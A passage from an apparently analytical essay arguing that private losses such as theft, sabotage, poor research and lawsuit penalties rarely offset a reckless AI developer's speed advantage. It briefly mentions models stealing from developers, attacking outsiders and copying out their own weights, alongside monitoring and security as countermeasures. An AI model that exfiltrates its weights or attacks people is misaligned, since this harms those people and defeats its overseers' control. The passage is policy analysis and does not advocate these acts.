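Failed training runs are unlikely to meet this standard. They can be expensive, but they often result from technical ambition or bad luck, which careful developers have too. A theft or act of sabotage could easily cost a small company a fifth of its resources, but to meet the standard, such incidents would have to happen to reckless developers about once every five periods and to prudent ones hardly ever.

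Poor research could do more to hold back a reckless developer, because it slows the developer down all the time. Suppose a reckless developer grows by 30 percent a year and a prudent rival by 24 percent, so the reckless one gains about 5 percent a year on its rival. If its models' bad work cuts its growth to 20 percent, it falls behind by about 3 percent a year, even without a visible accident. Of the kinds of failure in the table, this one best supports the hopeful argument. But it does so only if the prudent rival's models do better work and the reckless developer fails to notice the problem, which it would otherwise fix.

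Defective products and attacks on outsiders happen more often, but they have cost developers too little to offset the advantage of moving faster. Penalties would have to reach about 5 percent of OpenAI's revenue each year to cancel out a speed advantage of 5 percent a year. That is nearly 40 times the higher of the two totals calculated earlier for California's lawsuit.

Even private losses large enough to matter favour developers that protect themselves, whether or not they protect anyone else. A company could carefully guard its bank accounts, weights and training runs and still let its agents run unchecked on other people's computers. Some precautions protect both the developer and other people. Monitoring that catches a model stealing from its developer may also catch it attacking a stranger, and security that keeps thieves away from the weights also makes it harder for a model to copy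 them out. But a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on these precautions.
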